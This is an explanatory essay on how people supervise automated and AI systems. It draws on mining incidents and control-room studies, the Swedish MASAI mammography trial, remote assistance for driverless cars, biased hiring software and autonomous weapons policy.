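Mining companies began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008, so they have nearly two decades of experience supervising them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 in operation worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cites a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. The fleet was growing by 39% a year at the time, so it is probably much larger now.

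*Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (Leung, Hill and Melkumyan, 2023) covers iron ore mining in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, from the first survey to shipping. The table follows roughly the same order and adds underground loading. It shows common arrangements, but mines differ.

| Stage | What the model or machine does | What people do | Must they approve, or can they only correct? |
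|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Combines survey data and compares places to drill | Propose geological explanations and commit the money | Approve |
| Planning | Helps to model the ore and schedule the work | Choose what to mine and in what order | Approve |
| Drilling holes for explosives | Moves between holes and drills them | Set boundaries and watch several drills | Correct |
| Loading at the surface | Assists the driver | Drive the excavator | The excavator doesn't dig without them |
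| Haulage | Drives, brakes and dumps | Maintain the digital map, handle problems and recover trucks | Mostly correct |
| Loading underground | Drives to the dump and back | Fill the bucket by remote control | Needed for filling, correct the driving |
| Processing | Estimates what the ore contains and adjusts equipment | Check the estimates and change settings | Usually correct |
| Rail | Drives the train to port | Control trains and tracks from a distant centre | Correct |

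Some of these machines mostly follow programmed routes and react to sensors, with little machine learning. Their supervisors still have the problems described in earlier sections, and mines have documented those problems better than most workplaces.

### Choosing where to drill

Geologists can't see buried ore, so they measure gravity, magnetism and electrical conductivity at the surface or from the air. Software then works out which arrangements of rock could have produced the measurements, and usually there are many. In *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration*, Caers (2025) argues that companies tend to settle on one arrangement, interpret it in one way and drill where the result looks most promising. In his experience, they often find nothing and move on to another target without asking why.

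Caers, a geoscientist at Stanford, would divide the work differently. Geologists would supply several competing explanations of how the ore formed and where it could be. Modelling specialists would turn each explanation into a range of numerical models with probabilities. Software would then test whether any of these models could have produced the existing data, reject the explanations that fail, and calculate which new measurement would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. He thinks people are good at inventing explanations and interpreting how rocks are related in space and time, but worse at reading thousands of old reports, finding patterns in many variables at once, and judging how uncertain they should be.

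Suppose earlier drill holes have found copper, and geologists think the ore is equally likely to be a broad sheet that continues north or a narrow pipe that ends nearby. The company can afford one more hole, either close to the known ore or 400 metres to the north.

| | Hole near known ore | Hole to the north |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting ore if it is a sheet | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of hitting ore if it is a pipe | 80% | 5% |
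| Overall chance of hitting ore | 85% | 37.5% |
| Probability of a sheet after a hit | 53% | 93% |
| Probability of a sheet after a miss | 33% | 24% |
| Average chance of then picking the wrong shape | 45% | 17.5% |

The probabilities after drilling come from Bayes' rule. For a hit in the north, the sheet contributes 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 and the pipe 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the probability of a sheet is 0.35/0.375, or 93%. Before drilling, the company would pick the wrong shape half the time. The nearby hole would barely reduce that error rate, because it would probably hit ore whichever shape is correct. The northern hole is a much better test, even though it will probably miss.

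Caers recommends drilling first to decide between explanations, then to measure the volume of the ore, and only then to measure its *grade*, the concentration of metal. He says companies may not want to do this because small exploration firms often raise money by showing investors one hole that hit ore, which gives their managers a reason to choose the nearby hole whatever the software recommends.

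Managers are in the loop because drilling can't start until they commit the money. But the explanations that geologists proposed earlier may matter more than the managers' approval. Suppose a fault has shifted the northern part of the sheet 200 metres deeper, and no one thought of that. The northern hole misses the sheet, the calculation raises the probability of a pipe to 76%, and the company may abandon a large deposit. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the explanations people included. Testing against existing data gives some protection because it can show that every explanation on the list is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one.

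The best-known use of this approach is at Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia. Geologists re-examined old drilling data and proposed that the high-grade part was larger than people had thought. An AI planner then chose where to drill, one hole after another. Caers reports that this was much more efficient than drilling on a regular grid, but his own research group worked on the project, so an independent comparison would be useful. In another of his examples, geologists in northern Canada found nickel, copper and cobalt using a map that software updated during their fieldwork. They later confirmed ore at several places the map had marked on the ninth day. It is hard to say how good the map was without knowing how many of the marked places were barren.

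Caers also wants companies to consider a mine's social and environmental effects when they decide where to explore, because not every profitable deposit is worth the damage. This would be better than ignoring those effects, but the company would still make the decision. Weighing people's objections in a model does not give them the power to refuse. In the Pilbara, for instance, several Indigenous peoples hold native title to the land.

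### Watching several drills or bulldozers

After engineers plan the mine, drills make rows of holes for explosives. One person in a control room may run three automated drills, which can keep working through lunch breaks and shift changes. The operator is on the loop for each hole but also decides beforehand where the drills may go. Mistakes in that decision are easy to miss from a distance.

In May 2018, at a mine in Western Australia, someone made an error when updating the digital boundary for an automated drill. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, but it was still inside its digital boundary, so the system did not stop it. Workers saw it behind a drill with a driver on board and called the control room, and the operator stopped it about 15 metres away.

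Nobody gave such a warning in a 2019 collision in New South Wales. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers, each pushing earth along its own strip. A supervisor does the first push on a strip by remote control, and the bulldozer then repeats it alone for up to 12 passes. The trainee was trying to find a fault on one bulldozer when another reversed into an occupied excavator. The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres and kept hitting it while driving toward its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator driver was uninjured.

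The supervisor's screens had shown the excavator, but the workstation displayed four large camera views of the selected machine and only two small ones of each of the others. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say it is entirely understandable that the supervisor missed the excavator, since people are poor at watching for rare events. The excavator driver had also entered a strip that the mine's procedures reserved for the bulldozers. The procedure, the supervisor and the machine's own sensors all failed to stop the machine.

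### A driverless truck's shift

A large haul truck can carry 360 tonnes and weighs more than 250 tonnes empty. The following shift is a composite, based on how these systems commonly work and on incidents that the Western Australian mining regulator has published.

Fleet software assigns each truck to an excavator and then to a dump. A *controller* in a control room manages the plan for the whole fleet and can change an assignment, but trucks don't wait for the controller to approve each trip. The software also relies on people in the pit. At one mine, staff had to lock a working area electronically to keep driverless trucks out. Trucks drove in when people in light vehicles forgot to lock it or didn't press the button properly.

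*Routing.* The truck follows roads in a digital model of the mine. A colleague of the controller, called a *builder*, keeps this model up to date. Vehicles with drivers carry a screen that shows each truck's intended path. In August 2014 a truck turned into the path of a water cart, and the two collided. Staff had released a new turning loop in the control system without marking it on the ground or telling people what it was for. The water cart's driver had the screen but was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

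*Obstacle stop.* The truck brakes by itself when it detects something in its path. In the 2014 collision, it was travelling at about 40 km/h and detected the water cart too late. If a truck slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 40 km/h, or about 62 metres if a wet road halves its braking. The controller can slow the fleet down when roads are slippery, but can't feel the road and relies on people in the pit to report its condition. Ten of the regulator's summaries describe trucks that lost their grip on wet roads, in some cases just after a water truck had sprayed the road to keep down dust.

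*Remote assessment.* The controller tries to work out why the truck has stopped and whether it can carry on. If an automatic dump fails, for example, the controller can remotely order the truck to tip its load, but first has to check the signal light at the dump. Controllers at one mine sometimes tipped loads on a red light, a mistake that a driver in the cab could also have made.

If the controller can't solve the problem, someone drives out to inspect the truck. In December 2019 two trucks lost communication, and two operators went to move them. The trucks were in "exception" mode, with their brakes on because vehicles were nearby, rather than in "suspended" mode, in which people can approach safely. When the operators switched off their light vehicles, the system stopped registering them as obstacles and the trucks returned to autonomous mode. One truck moved as its operator was getting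 into the cab, and he braked and took manual control. The other sounded its horn and drove forward as the second operator was about to board, and he stepped out of the way.

The truck had stopped only for obstacles and could move without anyone's consent once they were gone, but the operators acted as though it needed consent. They didn't notice the lights showing which mode the trucks were in. The regulator also suspected that earlier communication problems had made the operators less wary.

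After a truck is recovered, it may return to autonomous work or someone may drive it away manually. In October 2018, a worker started a truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided. The first truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and the cab had no indicator to show this to the driver. Every part of the system worked as its designers intended.

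### What the incidents have in common

The regulator published 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. The most common type was a vehicle with a driver entering the path of a driverless truck. This happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision.

Several drivers had looked at the screen that was meant to prevent this. One, driving at night with a bright light in his eyes, misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from the truck. Another came within about four metres of a truck while looking at a screen that the mine had mounted between the front seats, away from the windscreen. Using a screen can make a driver less aware of what is outside, even when the information on it is correct.

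In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres in front of a driverless truck, which had braked for it. The driver didn't stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If so, the truck's good record made the driver more careless, and the same choice could have been fatal on a wet road.

The summaries can't show how often such events happen, because they cover only what the regulator chose to publish and don't include distances driven or hours worked. They also come from one Australian state. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, looked for incident reports around the world and found detailed ones only in Australia. Other countries may have fewer incidents or may just publish less about them.

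### The controller's twelve hours

One controller told a researcher that a fellow controller looks after an average of 25 trucks, with the help of one builder. That leaves less than 29 minutes per truck over a 12-hour shift, even if the controller does nothing else. The truck count comes from a single interview, so it may not be typical.

For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) spent six years observing seven control rooms at four Australian companies, some with driverless trucks and some without, and spoke to more than 100 people. She also worked as a controller for five months. Control rooms had looked calm and orderly to her as an observer, but no longer did once she worked in one.

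Controllers who had worked with both fleets with drivers and autonomous fleets had expected automation to make their work easier, but several told Chirgwin that it had made it harder. In a fleet with 40 drivers, each driver can notice a puddle, avoid a rock and sort out who goes first. Without drivers, many of those small decisions go to the control room. Chirgwin listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet. The controller was directly responsible for 52 of them, and no other role was directly responsible for more than 17. In autonomous control rooms, controllers had to act every few minutes, often on several things at once.

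Some of the extra work had little to do with automation. All the controllers she interviewed had to write shift reports, although the software already recorded much of what happened. Some companies put one person in charge of both driverless trucks and trucks with drivers, which need different kinds of instruction.

It was not uncommon for controllers at mine sites to go up to six hours without a break, even to use the toilet. Some fell asleep at their desks. Of 50 controllers Chirgwin asked, 38 reported health problems such as migraines, poor sleep and weight gain. She doesn't claim that the job caused these problems, and her study couldn't show that it did because it had no comparison group. Most controllers also said they liked the work.

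She had worked in the industry and knew the job well, which probably helped her notice things a visitor would miss but may also have coloured what she saw. She didn't count the errors that tired controllers made or missed. Still, a company that relies on controllers to catch problems should worry that they have nobody to relieve them. A shortage of trained controllers makes this worse, because companies won't release controllers for training, and overworked controllers leave.

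Several companies have moved controllers to offices in distant cities. Breaks were easier to take there, and people with families could avoid long stays at a remote mine. But Chirgwin found that many now drove home for over half an hour after a 12-hour shift, and that some seemed to have lost authority to make decisions. A controller far from the pit also depends more on the radio to find out that a road is wet.

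### What the industry's guidance leaves out

Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States for a study funded by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). They concluded that automation will probably make mining safer overall but that it also creates new risks. Burgess-Limerick's team at the University of Queensland reached a similar conclusion in its 2024 paper. Both lists of risks include faulty software and lost communications, as well as excessive trust in automation, mistaken inputs, confusion about which mode a system is in, heavy workloads and the loss of manual skill.

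Mines already have guidance on automation, including a Western Australian code of practice from 2015 and an international standard from 2019. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say this guidance doesn't cover how people and machines will work together in enough depth. They recommend *human systems integration*, a practice from the defence industry in which designers plan for staffing, training, workload and health from the start, and test designs with the people who will use them. They would require companies that sell automated equipment to provide a plan for doing this.

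The proposal would have helped in some of the incidents above. A test with a few operators might well have shown that people approach trucks in exception mode, or that the supervisor of three bulldozers doesn't look at the small pictures. Such a test would not be enough to determine how many trucks a controller can handle. For that, mines would need to measure how many problems controllers miss at different workloads.

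### Loaders underground

At Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales, operators run underground loaders from a control room on the surface. The loaders scoop up broken ore, carry it along a tunnel and dump it. Operators fill the bucket by remote control, then switch the loader to automatic for the trip to the dump and back. They are in the loop for filling and on the loop for driving. They can also adjust the automatic driving in advance, for instance by setting a lower speed limit on a damaged stretch of tunnel.

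*Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the operators helped redesign the system. Loaders under remote control were hitting the tunnel walls because operators couldn't judge distance on video. The operators suggested using the laser scanners that the loaders already had for automatic driving to show nearby walls in a different colour. Engineers did this and also made the loaders brake before hitting a wall. Another display now shows when the wheels are slipping, which was hard to see on video.

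Crews decided for themselves that one person should run three loaders, because running four was possible but too tiring. They also had the number of fault alarms cut, because operators had to acknowledge every alarm, including many that mattered only to engineers. At least once, an operator had become so used to the alarms that he didn't react to a critical one.

Automation succeeded at Northparkes, though the manager of the automation project there co-wrote the paper. At the 2026 World Mining Congress, Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas reported more problems at another Australian mine, an underground one that began automating its loaders in 2022 (*Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*). They interviewed ten people, including five control room operators, and watched the work for three days.

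Operators built their *situation awareness*, their grasp of what was happening and what was likely to follow, from screens and colleagues. The screens showed camera views, loader readings and visual warnings, and colleagues told them the rest in conversation or by radio. Both sources had gaps. The system had no audible alarms, and operators no longer heard the engine or felt the loader shake. They couldn't see the road well enough to prevent the tyres from slipping, so the mine added a rear camera. Shift handovers were short and varied between operators, so someone could take over a loader without learning about a hazard the previous operator knew well. The Wi-Fi also dropped out often during the visit.

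Operators disagreed about workload. One said it was much the same as driving a loader underground. Another found the control room harder because it was difficult to concentrate after watching screens for a long time. A third pointed out that conditions underground had put pressure on him too. The study included too few people to show which experience is typical, but their accounts are a good reason not to assume that automation makes the job easier for everyone.

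The missing sound is hard to replace. At Northparkes, the loaders had microphones, but operators kept the sound off because the noise annoyed them more than it helped. An operator in a cab hears one engine and notices when it changes, while someone supervising three loaders through speakers hears three engines at once. A few distinct warning sounds would probably help more than a live microphone, as long as they don't go off as often as the old alarms at Northparkes did.

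The operators in the later study also felt isolated. They worked a different shift from the crew underground and had little contact with the people who still drove loaders by hand. Their isolation is bad for safety as well as unpleasant, because colleagues are one of their two sources of information.

### A route planner for shuttle cars

In a *room-and-pillar* coal mine, miners cut out rooms and leave pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Shuttle cars carry coal from the cutting machine to a feeder, which puts it on a conveyor belt. Drivers sit low, and dust, darkness and plastic curtains limit their view, so they rely on the radio to avoid each other. *Human-Centered AI for Safe Shuttle Car Routing in Underground Room-and-Pillar Coal Mines* (Pollard, 2026) presents a system that recommends a route but keeps the driver in the loop by leaving the decision to them.

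The system has been tested in a browser simulation but not in a mine. Six people, most of them experienced miners, each took part in two sessions and made 14 round trips per session. Between the sessions, Pollard added sounds, an easier way to give feedback and the option to report several blocked passages.

| Average per person | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Time per trip | 37.3 seconds | 32.8 seconds |
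| Errors | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Trips that followed the recommended route | 91.8% | 99.3% |

The same six people took part both times, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement, as Pollard acknowledges. The last row has a more basic problem, because the system learned from artificial examples of routes that experts already considered safe. Drivers who agreed with it were mostly agreeing with their own habits, and one said the suggestions matched the routes he would have taken. As with the approval rates for AI agents, high agreement doesn't show whether drivers would refuse a dangerous route, so a future test could include a few dangerous routes.

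The simulation had three cars and seven destinations, and after training, the model reproduced the expected route for all 21 combinations. A printed list of routes could do the same. Drivers most need help when something unexpected blocks the usual way, and Pollard reports that the model doesn't yet cope well with complicated detours.

One shuttle car operator with 30 years in mining told Pollard that drivers had little need for AI because they know the routes. Others wanted to know where the other cars were. A live map of the vehicles might therefore be more useful than a recommendation and would leave the driver's judgment more independent.

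### Correcting an estimate at the processing plant

Crushers and screens bring the ore to a standard size, and some plants also remove impurities. Staff then blend ore from different places so that each shipment contains the amount of iron the customer ordered. To do that, they need to know what is in each stockpile. Leung and colleagues mention that researchers have proposed tracking ore with *Kalman filters*, a family of methods that combine a model's prediction with new measurements.

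Suppose the model predicts that the next batch contains 62% iron, with a typical error of 2 percentage points. An automatic sampler on the conveyor reads 60%, with a typical error of 1 point. The filter weights each figure by one divided by the square of its error, so the sample counts four times as much as the prediction. The new estimate is (62 + 4 × 60)/5 = 60.4%, and the control software adds richer ore to the blend.

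An operator on the loop notices that wet clay has partly blocked the sampler, so it is collecting only fine dust. The reading is wrong by much more than 1 point, but the filter can't detect this. The operator rejects the reading, the estimate goes back to 62%, and the software stops adding expensive ore that the blend doesn't need.

This kind of correction is easier to check than most, because a laboratory can test the finished batch within hours or days and the plant can compare both the operator's figure and the software's with the result. If operators are usually right to reject readings, engineers should make the software give the sampler's readings less weight, or install a sensor that detects blockages. If operators are usually wrong, the plant should find out why they distrust the readings. The findings may also help staff at the mine, who sometimes change where or how they dig when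 ore from one place keeps causing trouble at the plant.

### Are people better off outside the machines?

In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp in Western Australia. A tyre exploded and damaged the empty cab. A driver inside could have been seriously injured.

Mining companies' figures also suggest that driverless trucks are much safer. At BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, the rate of incidents with haul trucks fell by more than 90% over the four years in which it introduced driverless ones. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at sites with driverless trucks as at sites with drivers. These are the companies' own records, and neither comparison rules out other causes, such as better roads or newer equipment. But the bias would have to be very large to produce a 90% fall without any real improvement. Drivers and operators who work outside the cab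 also avoid years of dust, noise and vibration, which cause harm that incident reports don't record.

The remaining danger is greatest where people and driverless machines share the same space. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries from autonomous underground loaders, and think one reason is that mines keep people out of the areas where the loaders work. Surface mines could also separate traffic more strictly, but they still need graders, water carts and repair crews on the same roads as the driverless machines. Separation also depends on people. Underground, operators have started machines in a closed area while someone was still in another part of it.

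Productivity figures call for more caution, because most come from companies with a commercial interest in good results. Rio Tinto's driverless trucks reportedly outperform those with drivers by 14% on average. Northparkes reported 23% more ore per day from its automated loaders, and another mine reported drilling 37% faster. Gains of this size are plausible, since the machines don't stop for lunch or shift changes. But mines that gave up on automation are less likely to publicize their results, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that not every mine that tried automated loaders kept them.

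Data that make a mine safer can also make its workers easier to watch. The driver who crossed in front of a truck in January 2018 told nobody, and the mine found out by replaying vehicle movements, which is a good use of tracking. At Northparkes, managers can compare the productivity of individual operators, which might reveal a useful technique or might push people to work faster than is safe. Some mines also monitor truck drivers for signs of fatigue and send alerts to a dispatch centre. Drivers have a reason to welcome an alert that leads to a rest break, but warning letters would give them a reason to hide how tired they are.

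Automation also changes who can do the work. A thesis described in Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026) found that operators will need more computer and technical skills, but that knowledge of the mining process remains essential. Today's operators often gained that knowledge by driving the machines. The operator who lowers a loader's bucket by watching for the camera to shake may know what the shake means from having felt it, while someone who has only worked in a control room would have to learn it another way.

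Some coal mines have partly solved this problem by rotating crews, on different shifts, between the surface control room and the tunnels, where a machine cuts coal along a wall hundreds of metres underground. Crews keep their manual skills, share the tiring screen work and know the people they talk to by radio. Further automation would leave fewer underground jobs to rotate into, so mines would have to rely on simulators or on occasional manual work not needed for production.

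## What does the human supervisor do in medicine, driving, hiring and weapons?

Controllers of driverless haul trucks usually have minutes to work out why a truck has stopped. Supervisors in other fields may have days, or less than a second. Only some ever find out whether they were right. Breast-cancer screening, driverless cars, hiring and weapons cover most of that range.

### One radiologist or two?

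In European breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast), which is called *double reading*. They either clear her or recall her for more tests. They can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists.

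The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could choose which mammograms need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists used standard double reading for any examination the software failed to process.

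Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. They first read the images without marks, then switched on the software's marks for suspicious spots. The software provided these marks only for scores of 8 and above. It also flagged about the riskiest 1% of examinations as extra high risk. The researchers told radiologists to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

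Most of the results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from the trial's final analysis, published in January 2026.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
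| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The researchers did not time the radiologists, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving is about 970 hours.

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening. The number of these cancers was the trial's main measure, because it shows what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data therefore fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided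 in advance to accept. A press release from *The Lancet*, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), states that AI reduced these cancers by 12%, which the trial does not establish.

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. But including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 are probably cancers that the other group's next screening will find. Others may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm and were treated needlessly. The evidence on this is mixed. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least dangerous, but the AI group had 100 low-grade invasive cancers and the other group had 67. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening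 caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, but every extra cancer caught by screening raises this figure, whether or not it would have caused harm.

### What the radiologists still decided

A radiologist made every decision to recall or clear a woman, and was therefore in the loop in the strict sense. But the software set how many radiologists would read each woman's images, without anyone's approval. About 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, although a reader who was unsure could still ask for a consensus meeting.

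Radiologists often disagreed with the software. It flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall all of these women except the obvious false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% and sent about 400 home. Recalling everyone flagged would have raised the total number of recalls by more than a third. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists recalled 189 of those flagged, and 136 of them had cancer, so the radiologists seem to have chosen well. These figures don't show how many of the women sent home also had cancer.

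Most of the radiologists' readings were of examinations that the software considered low risk. In the same early analysis, the radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, they would read for about 100 hours to find each cancer. A health service could save much of this time by letting the software clear low-risk women without a radiologist, but some of those six cancers would have gone undetected for longer. Lång and colleagues also point out that the law and ethics of using AI without a radiologist are unsettled.

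The trial's designers showed radiologists the risk score in the hope that a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer and a low one less likely to recall a healthy woman. This goes against the usual advice to form a judgment before seeing the machine's. Lång and colleagues take the steady rate of false alarms as a sign that showing the score did no harm. That is reassuring about high scores, but a radiologist who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. The interval cancers are better evidence on that risk, and they give no sign that it happened. Lång and colleagues still warn that radiologists could rely on the software too much over time. Radiologists may also lose skill, as the next section discusses.

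The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed. It also used one AI system and one reading centre with 16 mostly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, notes that no other randomised trial has yet shown an increase in detection, and recommends that screening programmes test the software on their own patients before using it.

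### Who helps a driverless car?

A *safety driver* sits in a self-driving car, watches the road and can brake or steer at any moment. They are on the loop for everything the car does and may have only a second or two to react. A *remote assistant* works in an office that may be thousands of kilometres away and responds when a car with nobody at the wheel sends a request for help. The assistant might tell the car which lane is open at roadworks, but the car's software still does the driving.

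Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. One mine reported about 25 trucks per controller, but mine controllers also manage the whole fleet's work, while Waymo's assistants mostly answer questions. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the assistants work at four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines.

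It is hard to judge how much the cars depend on people without knowing how often the cars send requests for help. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. All seven refused to give it, according to his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo told him that the number was "not material", though The Verge reports that the company keeps detailed records of it.

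Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on the rate. Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every request took a minute and assistants never paused, they could answer at most about 1.8 requests per ride, but the real number could be a small fraction of that. Waymo may not want competitors to see the rate, but a low and falling one would be good evidence that its cars can drive without human help.

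Companies differ in how much control they give their assistants. At Waymo, only a US-based event response team could move a stopped car, by prompting it to creep forward at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, the team had done this only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The trucking company Aurora told Markey that its assistants cannot drive its trucks, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely.

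Markey's report also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has worked out a limit for remote advice. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter to someone steering it. If the car is waiting at a blocked junction, the delay should matter less than the several seconds an assistant probably needs to understand the scene. But a delayed picture becomes a problem if something changes while the assistant is answering.

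### When the advice is wrong

Companies usually design their cars to pull over if they lose contact or the delay is too long. The companies told Markey that the cars will also ignore dangerous advice from an assistant.

The second safeguard failed in an incident that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. According to Markey's office's summary of the findings, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out while children were boarding. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey asks in his report whether this or the delay contributed to the incident, but he gives no evidence for either. He is a critic of the industry and uses the incident to argue for federal standards.

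A more basic problem is that a car requests help when its software can't assess a situation well enough, so it may also be unable to detect a wrong answer. It can reject advice to drive through a wall that its sensors detect. But if it can't tell whether a bus is loading, it has much less basis for rejecting an assistant's answer that the bus isn't loading. As in the SCHUFA case on credit scores, advice can determine the outcome even though the recipient is free to reject it.

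Like other forms of deferral, remote assistance misses the mistakes that a car makes when its software has high confidence. A safety driver could notice that a car was about to run a red light, but a remote assistant would learn about it afterwards, if at all. Outsiders can't calculate how often assistants prevent or cause errors without the companies' records.

### Does a recruiter correct biased software?

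Hiring software scores applicants or recommends some of them, and a recruiter usually makes the decision. The recruiter can read the application as well as the recommendation, and can take hours or days if the employer allows it. The recruiter therefore seems well placed to stop discrimination.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with them, with specialists in fair AI and with policymakers.

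Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their supervision did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that ran the study, reports that some remained. Participants' own biases still affected their choices. In the interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

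The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system they had, so they were not simply approving everything. An earlier summary from 2024 described them as having "largely ignored" the advice. The two descriptions would be compatible if most decisions were between two options, because people choosing at random would then agree with any advice half the time.

Frequent overrides don't guarantee fair hiring, as an invented example shows. Suppose software compares 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, with one man and one woman in each pair, and recommends the man in 70 of them. A recruiter who follows 55% of the recommendations at random will choose about 52 men, which nearly removes the bias. Another recruiter also follows 55 recommendations, 42 of the 70 for men and 13 of the 30 for women, but chooses 59 men. An employer who looked only at how often recruiters overruled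 the software could not tell the two apart.

A recruiter also can't see discrimination in a single pair, because either choice could be reasonable. The pattern appears only across many decisions, which an auditor or a manager is more likely to add up than the recruiter. Recruiters who are told to watch for bias may therefore be unable to see it on their screens.

A study described by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, was more encouraging. It compared candidate lists produced by software alone, by recruiters alone and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first reviewed the recommended candidates and then searched for more themselves.

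The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Recruiters in the second study could add people the software had left out, while a supervisor who can only accept or reject a recommendation has fewer ways to correct it. A candidate list's gender balance is also different from the fairness of the final decision. Employers who want recruiters to counteract biased software could start by letting them search beyond its suggestions and giving them time to do so.

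### Approving an attack or supervising a weapon

Armed forces can keep a person "in the loop" for each attack, as with a remotely operated drone that fires only when its operator tells it to. They can also use a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, with an operator "on the loop" who may be able to stop it.

Someone who activates a weapon that selects its own targets may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). They can then supervise it only if it shows them the chosen target and leaves enough time to cancel the attack. The half-second that operators reportedly had with the C-RAM system is too short to examine a target. But when a system is meant to shoot down rockets, waiting for approval could let a rocket hit.

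An officer who receives a long list of suggested targets can approve them as carelessly as the clerk approved benefit claims. An approval can also go out of date. Suppose software correctly identifies an army lorry, an officer approves the attack, and ten minutes later an ambulance stops beside the lorry. The identification is still right, but the attack may now be unlawful, because the laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Someone has to be able to reconsider the attack until shortly before it happens.

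American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, and training and procedures suited to each system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. That is reasonable, but the flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

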